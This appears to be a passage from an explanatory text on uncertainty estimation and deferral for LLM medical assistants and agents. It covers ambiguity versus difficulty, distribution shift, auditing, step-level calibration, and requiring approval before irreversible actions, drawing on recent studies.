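Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding up the sequence probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of scoring only the most common one. When they mixed all four kinds of question, this gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement and 0.725 for semantic entropy. The gain is small. One weakness is that a model split evenly between B12 and folate would also get a high total, though only one can explain the patient's anaemia. On questions with one right answer, the sum did no worse than agreement (0.805 against 0.802), so such splits can't have hurt it much there.

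When any right answer will do, the assistant can give one or list several. But it needs to respond differently if the answers vary because the question is unclear.

### Telling an unclear question from a hard one

The question "What dose of B12 should this patient take?" has one answer for tablets and another for injections. If the assistant deferred to a doctor, the doctor would have to ask which was meant, and the assistant could ask that itself.

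Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced a way to separate the two causes of disagreement. A model writes several clarified versions $C$ of the question $X$ and answers each one. The entropy of the pooled answers $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + E_C\bigl[H(Y \mid X, C)\bigr].$$

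The first part measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains after clarifying. Suppose the assistant's answers divide evenly between two doses, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If it always gives one dose for tablets and the other for injections, all of that entropy is in the first part, and a clarifying question would resolve it. If the answers stay evenly divided under both readings, all of it is in the second part, and asking the patient won't help.

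The split depends on whether the model can answer correctly under each reading. A model that has learned only the tablet dose may give it under both readings, which makes the question look clear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) raises this objection to all methods that infer ambiguity from answers. It instead estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations of the question. This also saves computation, since the system may not need to generate an answer if it is going to request clarification.

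Ambiguity doesn't always raise uncertainty. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one asking for any of several right answers, and one with a key detail removed. Questions with several right answers made the models look too uncertain. Questions missing a detail often made them look too sure, because they settled on one reading and rarely asked for clarification. Stated confidence ranked second of 16 scores on the single-answer questions and last on those with several right answers. An assistant that asks for clarification only when its sampled answers disagree will therefore miss many unclear questions.

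The same weakness appears with medical questions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, had a language model rewrite clear exam questions as vague ones, then tested whether uncertainty scores could distinguish the two versions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.62 across four models and three question sets. A probe of the model's internal state reached 0.89 to nearly 1.00, though it may partly have learned to recognise the style of the rewriting.

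They then simulated clarification by replacing each flagged vague question with its clear original. Accuracy rose by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points, 9.5 on average. But every question in that test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have looked at least as good. The result is evidence that clear questions get better answers, but it doesn't measure how often the probe would ask patients to clarify questions that were already clear.

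Whether the assistant should ask first depends on the penalties involved. Suppose the penalty is 10 for an error, 2 for deferring and 0.5 for asking the patient, and that a useful reply lowers the chance of error to 5%. Asking and then answering has an average penalty of 1.0, half that of deferring. If the patient can't clarify, the assistant has to defer anyway, for a total penalty of 2.5. Asking first is therefore better on average than deferring at once if more than a third of patients can give a useful reply.

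### Adding ambiguity to error prediction

If ambiguity changes what a signal means, an estimate of ambiguity should improve a fitted combination of signals. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this with six uncertainty scores, five models and three sets of questions. The error rate rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but only slightly on ambiguous ones.

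Their main design trains one error predictor for unambiguous questions, $E_u$, and another for ambiguous ones, $E_a$. A third model estimates the chance $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous, and the system mixes the two predictions:

$$\text{predicted error score} = (1-\hat a)\,E_u + \hat a\,E_a.$$

The baseline is a single predictor that uses the same uncertainty scores but no ambiguity estimate. The table gives results for Qwen3 14B as prediction-rejection ratios (higher is better). AmbigQA consists of questions people typed into a search engine, with human labels for ambiguity. A language model labelled the trivia questions for ambiguity.

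| Questions | Scores used | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gain is large when the predictor uses semantic entropy alone and small when it uses all six scores. A second design, which adjusts the error score directly by the estimated ambiguity, did better on trivia with all six scores (0.813) but worse on AmbigQA (0.562).

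Oddly, estimated ambiguity often helps more than the labels do. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the estimate brings in other evidence about errors. Results for the weakest of the six scores support this explanation. On trivia, its ratio rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with estimated ambiguity but was 0.196 with the labels. The label column is therefore a better measure of what ambiguity itself contributes, which with all six scores is 0.02 on AmbigQA and almost nothing on trivia. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned their models on the same questions they report results for.

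The third set, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, had only 100 test questions. Labels raised the ratio on this set from 0.499 to 0.967, but this is weak evidence about other tasks because the graders accepted both "yes" and "no" for every ambiguous question.

How ambiguous questions are graded also matters for deferral. Asked how many levels Pac-Man has, a model can answer 256 (all of them) or 21 (those before the difficulty stops rising). The predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of error at 74%, and adding ambiguity to the predictor lowered this to about zero. The lower estimate is reasonable if either answer counts as right. But a patient who asks about a dose, meaning injections, and gets the dose for tablets has received a wrong answer, even if the grading accepts both.

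### When the mix of questions changes

The error rate for a pattern of signals stays fixed only while the mix of questions that produce it stays the same. In the hospital's records, the assistant was wrong on 12 of the 120 questions where token probability was the only warning signal. Suppose 100 of those questions were routine cases, with a 5% error rate, and 20 were about patients with rare blood disorders, with a 35% error rate. Then the hospital opens a clinic for blood disorders, and the proportions of routine and blood disorder cases reverse.

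| Only token probability warns | Routine cases | Blood disorders | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 10% |
| After | 20 | 100 | 1 + 35 = 36 | 30% |

The model is the same, and so is its error rate on each kind of case. But at a threshold of 0.2 the assistant should now defer these questions, and the anaemia question is one of them. In general, for signals $S$ and kinds of question $g$,

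$$P(\text{error} \mid S) = \sum_g P(g \mid S)\,P(\text{error} \mid S, g),$$

and a change in the mix alters the weights $P(g \mid S)$.

A logistic regression fitted to the old record would still predict an error rate of about 11% for these questions, even if it kept ranking questions well, as Chauhan and colleagues' combinations mostly did on new data sets.

A certified threshold fails too, because the new questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. The hospital's certificate that the agreement rule has a selective risk below 8% was based on 42 errors in 720 answers. If nothing else changes, the clinic adds 24 errors, and the true error rate rises to 66 in 720, or 9.2%.

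Separate thresholds for each group help only if the groups capture the difference that matters. When Salem and colleagues removed only the levels of difficulty from their tree of groups, their method exceeded its limit in 11% of trials, no better than a single threshold. But new calibration data restored the guarantees after a change of prompt.

A system can also apply stricter thresholds to questions that look unfamiliar. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested one such system 27 times on changed questions. With a 10% limit on selective risk, the system exceeded the limit in six of the tests. With a 5% limit it never did, but it answered only 1.4% of the questions. When the right option was removed from multiple-choice questions, the system abstained on only about 41% of them.

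### Auditing answered questions

In the new clinic example, the number of questions with each pattern of warnings is the same before and after the change. Counting warnings can't reveal it, so someone has to check answers.

Deferred questions need less extra grading, because the hospital can compare the doctor's answer with the one the assistant withheld. For answered questions, the hospital can have doctors grade a random sample from each pattern of signals. Suppose they grade 40 answers for which token probability was the only warning sign, and raise an alarm at eight or more errors. If the error rate is still 10%, the chance of a false alarm is 4%. If it has risen to 30%, the chance of an alarm is 94%.

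Sampling by pattern greatly reduces the number of answers the hospital has to grade. Across all answers, the error rate rises only from 5.8% to 9.2%, and detecting that rise with similar reliability would take about 650 graded answers. The hospital doesn't know beforehand which pattern will change, but under the agreement rule its assistant answers questions in only two patterns, so the hospital can grade 40 answers from each, or 80 in total.

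An audit can show that the error rate has changed before it can measure the new rate precisely. With 12 errors in 40 cases, a 95% interval runs from about 17% to 47%, which rules out the old rate of 10% but not a rate just under the 20% threshold. The sensible response is to defer cases with that pattern while doctors grade more of them, then refit the combination or certify a new threshold. The doctors should also note what the errors have in common. If most come from the new clinic, the hospital can add the clinic as a group and let the assistant keep answering routine cases.

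### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated task

An AI agent works through a series of steps, such as searching records, ordering a test and writing a letter, and each step depends on earlier ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin example to show why confidence in each step isn't enough to judge the whole task.

Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25 and the task never succeeds. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

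$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The uncertainty grows with the number of steps. If a task needs all 20 of its steps to succeed, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the task succeeds 36% of the time. If errors aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how they overlap. Guarantees for single steps also weaken as steps are added. Limiting each of 20 steps to a 1% chance of error guarantees only that the whole task has at most a 20% chance of error.

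Lin and colleagues measured how much errors cluster in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores in up to 50 steps. They counted a step as right if it didn't lengthen the remaining plan computed by an expert program. For Qwen3.5 9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, but 62% of runs had none by then. The product was too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

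Multiplying the agent's own stated confidences can instead give an estimate that is too high, because overconfidence compounds. When the researchers chained four independent questions, a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 per question became 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain.

### Stated confidence against the step number

A designer could instead ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues compared this forecast with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. In their tests, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions by searching documents in up to six steps, while Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B did the 50-step chores. The table covers the three open models. AUROC here measures how well a score separates steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones.

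| Model and task | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, searching | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, chores | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chores | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On the chores, the step number was clearly better on both measures. On the search task, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did. Gemini's runs were all short, so the step number ranked them no better than guessing (0.495). But Gemini's calibration error was 0.248, twice that of the weaker Qwen2.5 on the same questions.

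The step number predicts success well on chores because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the step limit. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is worse than chance because its forecasts rose as a run went on, while the real chance of success among unfinished runs fell. In the last ten steps, its forecasts were 83 points too high. All four models were overconfident late in the run.

Two signals from one agent can also be wrong in opposite directions. Late in the chores, Qwen3.5 overestimated the chance that the task would succeed and underestimated the chance that its current step was right. Averaging over all steps would hide much of this, so a designer needs to check each signal separately at different points in the run. The long runs come from only two fairly small models in one simulated setting, and stronger agents may behave differently.

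### Deferring before an irreversible action

The traces also suggest that a warning based on low confidence often comes too late. In runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama. At that step, stated confidence in the action averaged 0.86 for Qwen3.5 and 0.84 for Llama. The remaining plan later returned to its earlier length in about six runs out of ten, yet no more than one in ten of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder chores are probably part of the reason, since they would produce more errors and more failures.

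Even a perfect forecast of failure wouldn't settle when to defer. What matters is how much better the outcome would be if a person stepped in now. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called the intervention advantage,

$$A(h) = E[U \mid \text{step in},\ h] - E[U \mid \text{continue},\ h],$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $U$ is the value of the outcome. The agent should defer when $A(h)$ exceeds the cost of deferring. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person can be equally likely mistakes, but only the first is easy to reverse.

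Suppose the hospital's agent has a 15% chance of error both when it drafts a treatment plan and when it sends the plan to the pharmacy. Correcting a mistake in the draft counts as a loss of 1, a mistake that reaches the patient as a loss of 30, and deferring to a doctor who would catch the mistake as a loss of 2. The agent should write the draft without asking, because the expected loss is 0.15. It should defer before sending the plan, because the expected loss is then 4.5, even though its uncertainty signals could be identical at the two steps.

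Waiting to call the doctor can also help, as long as the agent's next steps are reversible. The agent can look up the methylmalonic acid result first, and may then not need to call. Calling helps much less once the patient has received the wrong treatment, so the hospital can require approval for every irreversible action, however confident the agent is. This rule doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake. In these traces, the agent usually stated a confidence of about 85% when it made the mistake.
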